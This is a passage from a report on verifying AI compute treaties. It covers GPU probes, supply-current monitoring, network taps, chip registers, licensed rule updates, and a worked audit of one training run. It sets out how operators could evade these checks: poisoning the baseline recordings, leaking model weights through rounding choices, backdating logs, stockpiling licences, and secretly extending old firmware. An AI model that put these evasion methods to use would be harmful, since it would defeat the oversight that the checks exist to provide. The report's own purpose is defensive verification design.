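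They tried four kinds of puzzle, or probe. Two ran on the T4, an older and smaller Nvidia chip, and two on the H100.

| Probe | What the chip has to do | Tested on | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try random inputs until a hash falls below a target | T4 | Use of general-purpose cores and memory |
| VDF | Run many chains of repeated squarings side by side | T4 | Use of general-purpose cores |
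| Matrix multiplication | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | H100 | Use of the circuits that do most AI work |
| Memory residency | Hash random data that should be in the chip's own memory | H100 | Use of the memory for something else |

The hash search depends on luck, so its solving times vary widely and the verifier needs many samples. The VDF times varied much less and grew almost in proportion to the number of squarings. The hash and VDF probes took longer when a language model was running on the chip, as did the matrix probe, and larger models caused longer delays. The verifier checks a matrix product by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a few random vectors, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

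In the memory test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with incompressible random data. It then sends fresh random values at unpredictable times, and the chip has to hash them together with the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's memory to make room for a model, the data has to travel back over a slower connection. Across 550 measurements, this added more than 350 milliseconds, and the response times with and without the move did not overlap. When Monfared and colleagues ran a model with 72 billion parameters, it pushed part of the data out of the chip's memory, and they could detect this from the delay.

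In ten-minute tests, the hash, VDF and matrix probes ran continuously, raised power consumption, took up memory and noticeably slowed the language models on the same chip. The memory test used almost no extra power and barely slowed the models, because it ran only at random moments within a two-minute window. However, a 60-gigabyte challenge leaves an honest operator only 20 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, so the test would be more practical for chips that the operator has declared idle than for chips at work.

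Monfared and colleagues did not set formal thresholds for each type of hardware or measure the rates of false alarms and missed cases. A threshold for the H100 won't suit other chips, because the extra delay is roughly the amount of data divided by the speed of the connection to the host. The T4 results for the hash and VDF probes are weak evidence of how well those probes would work on the H100s in the dispute.

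Another machine could also answer in the busy chip's place. Monfared and colleagues chose puzzles that suit GPUs and can use rounding patterns to exclude other chip models, but they accept that a second GPU of the same model could answer. That may be harmless in a commercial setting, but in the treaty dispute an operator could use spare, undeclared H100s to make its declared chips look idle. Purpose-built squaring circuits might similarly answer the VDF probe in place of a declared chip.

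Filling a chip's memory with random data also erases what was there before. Cankaya suggests using this to wipe whole groups of machines. If inspectors wiped the operator's cluster on the day the treaty took effect, the operator could not continue from weights left in its memory. Wiping the working memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping the built-in solid-state drives would take several hours. The inspectors would have to stop the machines from getting answers to a probe from one another, either by disconnecting them or by detecting the one to two microseconds of delay this adds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe can tell one server's memory from another's by this delay.

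### Measuring the supply current

A verifier can also monitor a chip from outside, without sending it any puzzles. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The operator can't edit such a recording, so the verifier can compare it with the log hour by hour.

Some earlier methods build a classifier from examples of AI training and other work. In Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a classifier that used the chips' readings identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. According to Kimpson, the classifier's detection rate fell to 43% for one disguised form of fine-tuning. An operator who controls the host could also forge the readings, because they come from the chip.

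Kimpson instead recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The permitted work was idling, reading prompts and generating text. The method has two steps:

1. A statistical model learns from recordings of the permitted work and gives every five-second window a score for how unusual it is.
2. A second set of permitted recordings fixes the threshold, at the score that 95% of its windows stay below.

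Kimpson then disguised training in five ways, including alternating it with text generation, running both at once, varying the timing of the steps and lowering the chip's power limit. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, although it had not been fitted to any examples of training. Kimpson measured this on recordings used while developing the method, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new data.

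In the fresh test, which covered a separate day, Kimpson hid training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes within periods of text generation. The system raised an alarm if three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. It found all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. These episodes used only one disguise, alternating training with text generation.

The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, and less than half an hour of the test was text generation. Even so, a cluster would need a much lower rate or an automatic way to dismiss most alarms. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, and scientific computing set it off almost all the time.

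The method is easiest to attack while the verifier is recording the permitted work, because that happens on the operator's own chips. In one experiment, Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold. The threshold rose so far that the system no longer detected any training in the recording where training and text generation ran together at full speed. The system still raised no alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have seen nothing wrong. The system also missed undisguised training once training of the same kind made up 7% of the recordings that the statistical model learned from.

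Honest mistakes can also make the system miss episodes. When Kimpson left idling out of the model's recordings but kept it in the data used to set the alarm threshold, the system missed all 188 episodes. When idling was missing from both, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, which at least lets the verifier know that something is wrong.

The verifier can test the system by running known training and checking that it sets off the alarm. This test would have exposed the mistake with idling. It would have missed the 18 added windows, because undisguised training still set off the alarm, so the test work has to resemble what an operator would try to hide. Kimpson also advises inspectors to witness the recordings and spread them over several days, since recordings from a single session led to false alarms on 29% of the text-generation windows from other days.

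Classifiers may not work on hardware or programs they weren't trained on, and recording on the operator's own chip avoids this problem. Kimpson tried two published classifiers on the H200 recordings. One missed all the training that ran alongside text generation at full speed, and the other labeled all permitted prompt-reading as training. But the study covered one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than the models a treaty would limit. It didn't test one sensor on several chips, or an operator who adapts its disguise to the detector.

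### Recording network traffic with taps

The design from April 2026 by Cankaya and colleagues doesn't require a chip that both sides trust. It records everything that enters or leaves the data centre, so that the operator can't take out the results of hidden work unnoticed. The hardware sits on the cables between the cluster and the outside world:

1. A filter overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message. It replaces them with random values that the two sides generate jointly. Each side commits to a value before either reveals one, so neither can choose the outcome.
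2. The filter holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message.
3. The verifier's processor hashes the content of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The operator recalculates the hashes to make sure that the device isn't leaking its data.
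5. Both sides record when each hash arrives.

The device doesn't send timestamps because their last digits could carry hidden information. The verifier dates the hashes with its own clock, so the operator can't backdate traffic. The splitters are just pieces of glass, so both sides can inspect them under a microscope.

The operator keeps the original traffic and a log describing it, for example as answers to customers or file transfers. Months later, the verifier can pick hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. Cankaya proposes checking this data inside the operator's own building, on at least three isolated computers from different supply chains. The operator, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one. The computers compare the data with the hashes, repeat the computing that supposedly produced it, and release a verdict only if they all agree. If the operator can't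 produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated computing gives a different result, the two sides have to find out whether the log was false or something broke.

The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the cluster. As with inspecting processors, 300 random checks are usually enough to expose cheating that affects 1% of the entries, and 3,000 are usually enough for 0.1%. In the treaty dispute, the verifier could concentrate on the days around the deadline.

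Rounding differences are again the main weakness. If the verifier has to tolerate small deviations when it repeats a model's answers, the operator can hide information in the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). A cluster of 200,000 chips answering customers at full capacity could then leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the 10,000-chip cluster in the dispute would need about 46 days. Reproducing the arithmetic exactly would prevent most of this leakage. The operator could also send messages through deliberate "hardware failures", but only about a thousand bits a day for the larger cluster.

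Taps at the boundary also don't stop hidden training. They make it hard to get the finished model out, but the operator could still use it inside the boundary. Cankaya says that checking a large training run might require the monitored area to include the whole cluster. Otherwise the taps would have to record the much heavier traffic between the chips, probably by random sampling. The building also needs guards, cameras and sensors to ensure that the operator has no other way to communicate with the cluster, such as by radio or through the power lines.

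Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. Deutsche Börse in Frankfurt captures and timestamps its trading traffic with 60 network devices, according to Cankaya. But an exchange does not expect its own data centre to send secret messages. Nobody has built the full device for AI clusters. Cankaya and colleagues have run only a software simulation, and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

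### Undeclared chips

These methods apply only to chips the verifier knows about. If the operator in the dispute has another 1,000 H100s in an undeclared building, those chips could use up the treaty's allowance for further training in about three days. The logs, current recordings and network hashes from the declared cluster would all be accurate but show no sign of it. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared hardware from their design.

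Shavit proposes an international register of who owns each chip. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, so monitors could count the chips as they leave the production line. Each company that handles a chip on its way to the final owner would be responsible for it, and if chips went missing, suspicion would fall on the last holder. During their random visits, inspectors could check the register by asking to see chips with particular serial numbers, which an owner who had secretly sold them couldn't produce.

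A register started now would miss many of the chips already sold. If a million chips have no known owner, a secret cluster of 1,000 chips would need only one in a thousand of them. Older chips may also lack the security features that logging requires. Shavit concludes that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs that a verifier can reliably detect. That minimum should fall as old chips become obsolete, unless new ones also go unregistered.

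A verifier might still discover a secretly trained model if the operator later ran it on a declared chip, because a snapshot would then contain weights that can't be traced to any transcript. If the model stays on undeclared chips, the verifier has to find the building that houses them through other evidence, such as its power use, cooling or purchases.

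## Showing when the rules on a chip changed

An accurate record of a training run doesn't show that the run was legal if the limit changed at about the same time. Suppose the parties to the treaty lower the limit on new training runs from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. Every registered chip has a guarantee processor that enforces the limit in a rule file. Version 7 of the file contains the old limit and version 8 the new one. In April, the operator of the 10,000 H100s completes a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which only version 7 allows. Four dates could matter in the dispute that follows.

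| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The last required party signed version 8 | The signatures, with a witness's receipt for the complete set |
| Publication | Operators could obtain version 8 | An entry in a public log, and copies of the file with several parties |
| Installation | A particular chip stored version 8 | Attestations from that chip before and after the change |
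| First enforcement | The chip applied version 8 to its work | A signed receipt naming the version in force |

To date their approval, the parties should include a beacon value in the file before signing it and send the complete set of signatures to a witness afterwards, because signatures alone don't show when they were made. The file itself should be published, not just its hash in a log, because operators need the file to install it.

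Each chip has its own installation date. If a chip attests to version 7 on 10 May and version 8 on 12 May, each time in answer to a fresh nonce, it installed version 8 between those dates. It may start enforcing the new rules later, because the new file might take effect only after a restart, or the chip might let a running job finish under the old rules. A verifier can test enforcement by having the operator submit a job that version 7 allows but version 8 forbids, and checking that the chip blocks it.

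The agreement also has to specify which date binds the operator. If it is the approval date, the April run was illegal, even though the chips allowed it.

### How several parties approve an update

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an update process in which at least *k* of *n* named parties must sign. The guarantee processor handles a new file as follows:

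1. It hashes the file.
2. It discards signatures from anyone not on its list of approvers, and any second signature from the same approver.
3. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and the approver's public key.
4. It accepts the file once it has *k* valid signatures. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

Without the second step, one party could approve an update alone by signing several times. The procedure doesn't check dates, so a chip accepts a complete set of signatures whenever the operator supplies it.

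The number of signatures required can depend on the change. With five approvers, the rules might require four signatures for new firmware but only three for moving the FLOP limit within a fixed range, such as 10^23 to 10^25. Lowering the limit to 10^22, outside that range, would take four.

An update can also change who approves later ones. Suppose version 7 replaced approver E with approver F. To check whether version 8 was valid, a verifier has to start from the list installed at the factory and check every update in order. The parties can make that order provable by including the previous version's hash in each new file. Chips that still run version 6 are a weak point because E is still on their list and could, with two current approvers, change their limit.

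### Licences that force an update

Approving and publishing version 8 doesn't make anyone install it. If the chips only report which rules they run, voluntary updates are enough, since the report names the version. To enforce new rules, Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip stop working unless it regularly receives a licence naming the lowest rule version it accepts. A command to stop would be less reliable because, as Petrie and colleagues note, the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), licences don't need an internet connection because operators can bring them in on a physical drive.

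With licences that last 90 days, the change from version 7 to version 8 could go like this:

- **28 February:** The operator renews its licences, which accept version 7 or later.
- **1 March:** The last required approver signs version 8.
- **2 March:** Version 8 appears in the public log. All licences issued from now on require it.
- **29 May:** The old licences expire. The operator installs version 8, and its chips start to enforce the new limit.

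The operator has kept using the old rules for 88 days after the new ones were published, without forging anything. In that time, its cluster could complete about 30 runs at the old limit. Shorter licences reduce the number of such runs but have to be issued more often.

| Licence length | Most computing possible under the old rules | Licences per year for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 41,000 |
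| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 122,000 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 521,000 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.65 million |

A computer can easily sign a few million licences a year. The main burden is that an honest operator's chips stop if a licence arrives late. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends that licences last for days, so operators have time to restore a broken connection or fetch licences by satellite or courier. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so that frequent licences can enter a secure building without letting secrets out.

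Existing chips may also lack the memory for frequent renewals. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes recording each licence in permanent fuses on the chip so that operators can't reuse it. However, Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits can accept a new licence only every 18 days on average over five years. A chip that sends a fresh nonce with each request doesn't need this record.

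An operator who expects stricter rules might stockpile licences. Four unused 90-day licences that accept version 7 would let a chip keep running under the old rules for almost a year. Petrie's firmware design counters this by having chips attest that they have used their old licences before the regulator issues more. A calendar expiry date in each licence would also work.

The parties could avoid most of the delay by publishing version 8 three months before the new limit applies. Every chip would install it at its next renewal and switch to the new limit on a date written in the file, so all the chips would change over together, to within the error of their clocks. But operators would have three months to rush through large runs, and the method is too slow for an emergency.

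### Expiry by clock or by cycle count

A licence can expire on a calendar date or after a certain amount of use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists quantities a chip could meter, including calendar time, running time, energy and arithmetic operations. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, which every AI chip can already track. Its example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up in 7.7 days.

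Use-based licences let an operator save up time under the old rules. Suppose each chip receives enough cycles for 90 days of use on 28 February, and the operator leaves half of its chips idle. In December, nine months after version 8 replaced version 7, those 5,000 chips could still run version 7 for 90 days and perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. In Petrie's off-switch design, the allowance falls with each operation and resets to zero when the chip loses power, so the operator would have to keep the idle chips switched on to preserve their allowance.

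A secure clock prevents this kind of saving because the licence expires whether or not the chip is being used. However, an owner who can slow the clock can make the licence last longer. A cycle counter is simpler and firmly limits how much computing the operator can do under the old rules, but not when they do it. A licence that ends at a date or a cycle count, whichever comes first, would limit both the amount and the timing.

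### Old versions and secret extensions

After an inspection, the operator might replace version 8 of the firmware with version 7. Version 7's signatures are still valid, so checking them won't prevent this. Rollback protection stores a minimum version number in memory where it can only increase, and the chip won't start firmware with a lower number. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has this feature.

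The verifier has to see the stored minimum version as well as the version in use. A chip running version 8 with a minimum of 7 can still go back to version 7, so Petrie's firmware design would add the minimum to the chip's attestation. The chip's owner can also install any signed version above the minimum. If version 9 repairs a security flaw in version 8, the owner of a chip with a minimum of 7 can still install version 8 and exploit the flaw.

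Rollback protection can reward a state for delaying an update. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a state could wait until its rivals have installed a stricter version. The rivals couldn't return to the old version, so the state would be the only one able to break the new rules until its own licences expired.

Rule files in Aarne and Petrie's design expire after a set time, for example three months, so all the chips would lock down if the approvers failed to agree on a new version. To prevent this, some of the approvers could extend the life of the current version. But if one signature is enough for an extension, a state could also cheat by signing version 8 in public and secretly extending version 7 for its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that version 8 existed.

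A public log of rule versions could prevent secret extensions if chips accept only updates and extensions that come with proof of inclusion in the log. A state would then have to publish an extension before using it. The log needs independent witnesses, because otherwise its operator could show some data centres a different history from the one everyone else sees.

### Proving that a party did not sign

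Anyone can prove that a state signed an update by showing the signature, but to prove that it never signed one, the state has to account for every use of its private key. A signature's absence from the public log shows only that the state didn't publish it, because the state could have signed the file on an isolated computer and carried the result to a hidden data centre.

Such proof would be useful when chips go missing. A government might report that 1,000 chips were lost in transit while secretly running them elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues note that if a government could show that nobody had issued licences for the missing chips, other states would know that the chips weren't operating, even though inspectors couldn't find them.

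Petrie and Aarne think this would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key. Each approver could create its key inside a sealed device that never releases it. The device would number every signature and keep a list of what it signed. Suppose the approver discloses signatures 1 to 57. The verifier sends a nonce, and the device returns a signed answer numbered 58. If all 57 earlier signatures are for known files, the key hasn't signed anything else, as long as the device is sound and no copy of the key exists.

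That last condition conflicts with good security practice. If an accident destroyed the only copy of a licensing key, every chip that depended on it would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie's off-switch design therefore calls for several encrypted backups in different places, and the verifier would have to account for each one.

The verifier doesn't always need this proof from every party. An update that needs *k* of *n* signatures can't have had enough if *n* − *k* + 1 parties didn't sign it. Under a four-of-five rule, proof from two parties is enough. If chips accept only logged files, the verifier can instead check the log and a sample of chips, because the chips would reject a signed file that wasn't in the log.

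### A rule about the age of data

Some rules include dates. Petrie and Aarne describe one that would stop an operator from splitting a banned training run into several permitted ones. Compute receipts record the number of operations behind each result, but data from outside the cluster has no receipt. An operator could stop training at the limit, take the weights out of the cluster and bring them back as "data" for a supposedly new run.

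Under the proposed rule, outside data has to wait unless an auditor inspects it and vouches for its origin. The guarantee processor enforces the wait by admitting a file only if an auditor or a public blockchain recorded its hash a set time earlier, such as three months. Nobody can hash the weights before computing them, so the waiting period can't begin until the previous stage has ended.

In Petrie and Aarne's example, chips halt each run at 10^26 FLOP and an operator wants to reach 10^27. That takes ten stages and, with a three-month wait for each, at least 30 months. But there are only nine waits between ten stages, so the waiting takes 27 months unless the data for the first stage has to wait too. Computing time adds to this. A cluster of 300,000 H100s, thirty times as large as the one in the dispute, would need about ten days per stage. It could finish in just over three months without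 the rule, but the nine waits raise the total to about 30 months.

A forged date would let someone skip the three-month wait between stages. If an auditor signs a statement in June that it saw the hash in March, the next stage can begin immediately. A single corrupt auditor or stolen key could do this for all nine waits, so the rule should require several independent witnesses or a blockchain. Bitcoin timestamps can be off by two or three hours, which hardly matters over three months. A delay computation would be a poor substitute, because a forger who could run it 10 times faster could produce a 90-day chain in nine days and finish all ten stages in about six months.

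The operator could also set the chip's clock three months ahead, instead of changing the hash's date, so that a new hash looks old enough. To stretch a licence, an operator would set the clock back. If both rules use the same clock and licences expire on calendar dates, setting the clock ahead also makes the licence expire, and the chip stops. The cheat then works only if the operator can set the clock back again.

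A chip could measure a three-month wait without a clock by counting Bitcoin blocks. Bitcoin adds about 13,000 blocks in that time, so the chip could require that many after the block that recorded the hash. To fake the wait, a forger would have to repeat the mining for all of them.

This would also burden honest developers, who would have to send this month's news or customer data to an auditor or wait to use it. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts in immediately and log the total, so that an operator couldn't smuggle in a large model piece by piece.

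### Who controls the rules

Companies and governments can already change the conditions for using chips abroad without the consent of the countries where the chips are. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will send inspectors to check overseas cloud providers, in addition to requiring its verification tool. The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips. According to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates potentially infeasible, but Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement them.

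Whoever controls the signatures on remote rule updates could limit what another country's data centres compute, or shut them down. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of international agreement. In a ruleset agreement, chips enforce rules that the parties update jointly. In a verification agreement, each state controls its own chips and uses them to prove that it is following the agreed rules. If it stops, the others can retaliate.

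The case for joint rulesets is that AI is changing too quickly for anyone to write permanent rules now, and that requiring joint approval would stop any state from suddenly freeing its chips on its own. But a state that joined would depend on its rivals' signatures. If every approver has to agree, each can veto a harmful change, but the most risk-tolerant approver can also block a necessary change. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign anything and let everyone else's licences run out. With majority voting, the other states could combine to slow down a type of chip that only one country uses, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto.

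Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable than a joint ruleset. If one side broke the agreement, the other could respond immediately, whereas under a joint ruleset the compliant side's chips would still be locked. The exception would be if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, which they considered implausible in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise in which each state locks its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period. The chips prove to other states that the commitment exists and when it ends. If each state promises to renew well before that date, a missed renewal gives the others some warning.

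States might also accept remote updates more readily if the updates could not restrict certain uses. Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose licence expired would revert to this baseline instead of shutting down. The baseline might allow any computing on small clusters, and large-scale use of particular models that the parties had approved as safe.

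The baseline protects owners only if nobody can change it without their consent, which also means that nobody can force them to repair it. If researchers found a flaw that let a large cluster pass as many small ones, the operator could let its licences expire, fall back on the flawed baseline and train without a limit. The dates of later updates would be irrelevant, because the chips would no longer be running them. A very restrictive baseline would leave less to exploit but would offer owners little protection. Aarne and Petrie also consider allowing rules only to become looser over time. Owners would then have no reason to fear future updates, but the parties couldn't respond to new dangers or force anyone to install a security fix.

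It is unclear whether leading states would accept any of these arrangements. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle to hardware-based governance than technical feasibility, and that chipmakers would rather meet one multilateral standard than make separate products for each country's rules. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include offline licences and four include kill switches, but the comparison leaves out conflicts over sovereignty.

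## A worked audit of one training run and one rule change

An auditor still has to combine all this evidence into a verdict. This example audit returns to the opening dispute, with a longer run and a higher limit so that the type of chip matters. The operator, its chips and its rules are fictional.

The operator declares that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, from the start of 23 March to the start of 21 June. Version 3 of the agreed rule file limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP. Version 4 lowers the limit to 5 × 10^25 and applies to any run that ends on or after 1 July, ten days after the declared end. The auditor arrives on 29 September, 100 days after the declared end.

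The new limit is within the range of real proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, four of which would ban training above a fixed total of compute. The four limits run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

### From chip-hours to operations

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit in which a cloud provider estimates each customer's computing:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

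Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. The provider adds up the customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours on its bills.

The declared run took 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, about the same as an H100, and achieves 40% of it, the run used 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the run used another manufacturer's chip with a peak rate of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, also at 40%, the same chip-hours come to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

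| Peak operations per second | Total at 20% utilisation | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 (slower chip) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| 2.5 × 10^15 (faster chip) | 3.9 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

At 40% utilisation, a run on the slower chip is below both limits, so it is legal whenever it ended. A run on the faster chip at the same utilisation is legal only if it ended before 1 July.

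The auditor can't assume 40% utilisation, because the slower chip would exceed the new limit at 64% and the faster one at 26%. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, and developers commonly achieve about 50% in training. Counting operations from the model and its training data is safer. A common approximation is six operations per weight for each token. A model with 500 billion weights needs about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP for 10.4 trillion tokens and 7.8 × 10^25 for 26 trillion. This count doesn't depend on the chip, so the auditor can use the chip-hours separately to look for hidden work.

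The rule also has to define what counts as an operation. Chips often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later, because this can be quicker than fetching them from memory. Baker and colleagues distinguish model operations, which count each calculation once, from hardware operations, which include the repeats. If repeats added 30% to the run on the faster chip, its total would rise to 10.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above even the old limit.

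The total computing used in a training run is only a rough measure of risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses thresholds on this total because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to base an agreement on evidence that each model is safe. Cankaya expects totals alone to be too coarse to catch secret development, and wants evidence that identifies every piece of work the chips do.

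### Going through the file

The auditor starts with the wording of the claim. "The run ended on 21 June" is too vague, so the operator has to name the model by the hash of its final weights, identify the chips and state the number of operations. It also has to declare that it has not trained these weights further.

The operator derived the random starting weights from a beacon value released on 23 March, so the run can't have begun earlier. At 01:01 on 21 June, witnesses from both states received the root of an hourly tree that contains the hash of the final weights. The weights therefore existed almost ten days before the new limit. These dates also cap the computing that the declared chips could have done. At their full rate, 10,000 of the slower chips could have performed at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the 90 days. That is above the new limit, so the dates alone can't establish whether the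 run exceeded it.

Each chip's guarantee processor signs one log entry an hour, so a complete log of the run has 21.6 million entries. The auditor checks the signatures, firmware hashes and counters, and finds 8,000 entries missing. The signed entries also name the chip model, but the auditor relies on the manufacturer for its peak rate, and the manufacturer may be helping the operator. If the manufacturer listed the faster chip at 10^15 operations per second, the auditor would underestimate the run by 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip's performance with that of known chips. For more precision, inspectors could strip a sample chip layer by layer, scan it to work out how many operations it performs per clock cycle, and measure its clock speed from its electromagnetic emissions.

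The auditor then repeats ten random segments of the training, and one result differs slightly from the recorded checkpoint. To see whether the declared work explains all the chips' time, the auditor uses a formula from Baker and colleagues:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

If the operator used the slower chip and the auditor assumes that efficient software would reach 50% utilisation, the declared run accounts for only 17.3 million chip-hours. The other 4.3 million would be enough for 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden training. If the auditor assumes 40%, the declared run accounts for all the chip-hours. A high assumption makes it harder to hide work but can make an honest operator with slow software look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what developers can achieve in practice, and possibly helping the operator's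 engineers to reach it.

The operator says that its chips have only answered customers' requests since 21 June. Training repeats the same steps, so its power draw tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In an example in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), training has a rhythm of 0.9 cycles per second, while answering requests has none. The auditor's meter recorded such a rhythm for six hours on 26 June. Filtering out a narrow band of frequencies around the rhythm would hide it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead calculates the most hidden computing, of any type, that is consistent with a power recording. A recording with no alarms is weaker evidence, since Kimpson found that an operator can blind a detector by training while the verifier records the permitted work.

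For the rule change, the auditor looks up version 4 in the public log. The last approver had signed it by 1 June, and it appeared in the log on 3 June. When sent fresh nonces, a sample of chips reported version 3 on 20 June and version 4 on 30 June, but 200 other chips still reported version 3 on 5 July. Under the agreement, the limit that applies to the operator depends on when the run ended. The installed version doesn't determine it, because chips can keep enforcing old rules until their licences expire.

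Finally, the auditor considers what the file leaves out. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) distinguishes a correct declaration from a complete one, which covers every chip capable of training a model. It proposes looking for undeclared chips by accounting for the electricity on a national grid, but does not cover power that a data centre generates for itself. How much a small hidden cluster matters depends on the declared model. If the model was trained on the slower chip, the operator could add 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP before reaching the new limit, which would take 1,000 hidden chips of the same type about 18 months. If it was trained on the faster chip, it is already above the limit, and any further training after 1 July would break the rule.

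### Innocent and guilty explanations

Some of the findings in the table apply only to the slower chip, as marked.

| Finding | What it supports | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses had the hash of the final weights by 01:01 on 21 June | The declared model existed before the new limit | The run ended as declared | The operator went on training a copy |
| 8,000 log entries are missing | The log covers 99.96% of the chip-hours | Repairs | Somebody removed chips to extract their keys |
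| A repeated segment differs slightly from the checkpoint | The checkpoint probably came from the declared data | Rounding on a different type of chip | The operator invented the segment and stayed within the tolerance |
| 4.3 million chip-hours have no explanation at 50% utilisation (slower chip) | The declared run explains at least 80% of the chips' time | Inefficient software | A hidden run of up to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
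| A training-like rhythm lasted six hours on 26 June | Something repetitive ran after the declared end | Scientific computing | Further training, of about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation (slower chip) |
| 200 chips still ran version 3 on 5 July | These chips were not yet enforcing the new limit | Their licences had not expired | The operator delayed the update to finish another large run |

The parties need to agree in advance what to do about such findings. Cankaya points out that an operator has less to fear from an audit if it can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but that a verifier who treats every fault as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. Testing the equipment beforehand would show which false alarms are common. Cankaya then wants a fixed series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by attributing the anomaly to error or malice.

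Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a suspicion. For the rhythm on 26 June, the auditor could first ask the operator to explain it, then check more chips and records from that day. If doubts remained, the auditor could ask to see the program itself, which would reveal trade secrets. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the cluster shut down during the investigation. The other parties could also impose part of a penalty for an unresolved suspicion, so that an operator can't gain by committing many small, ambiguous violations.

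### The verdict in three cases

In the simplest case, the operator anchored its logs with outside witnesses every hour and the hardware is sound. If the open questions have innocent answers, the declared run is legal on either chip, because it was small enough for the slower chip and ended in time for the faster one. This verdict covers only the declared model and the registered chips.

Suppose one sealed module signs the logs for the whole cluster, and the operator extracted its key on 1 June. The end date still holds, because the witnesses' receipt of 21 June doesn't depend on that key. But any entry written since 1 June may have been false when it was written, including those that show the chips answering customers' requests. Between 21 June and the audit, the slower chips could have performed 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden training and the faster ones 8.6 × 10^25. The auditor can clear the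 declared model but not the cluster's later work, unless power recordings or network traffic account for it. If nobody knows when the key was extracted, the auditor can't trust the contents of any entry, including the chip model, and has to measure the chips' speed directly.

In the third case, the operator has no outside anchors, only a VDF chain that it says it started from the hash of the final weights on 21 June. The verifier had no meters on site either. By the audit the chain is 100 days long, but if the operator had a machine ten times faster, the chain proves only that ten days have passed. The operator could have finished training as late as 19 September and backdated the start of the chain. If the repeated segments confirm a total of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the run on the slower chip is still legal. For the faster chip, the auditor can't tell whether the operator broke the rule.

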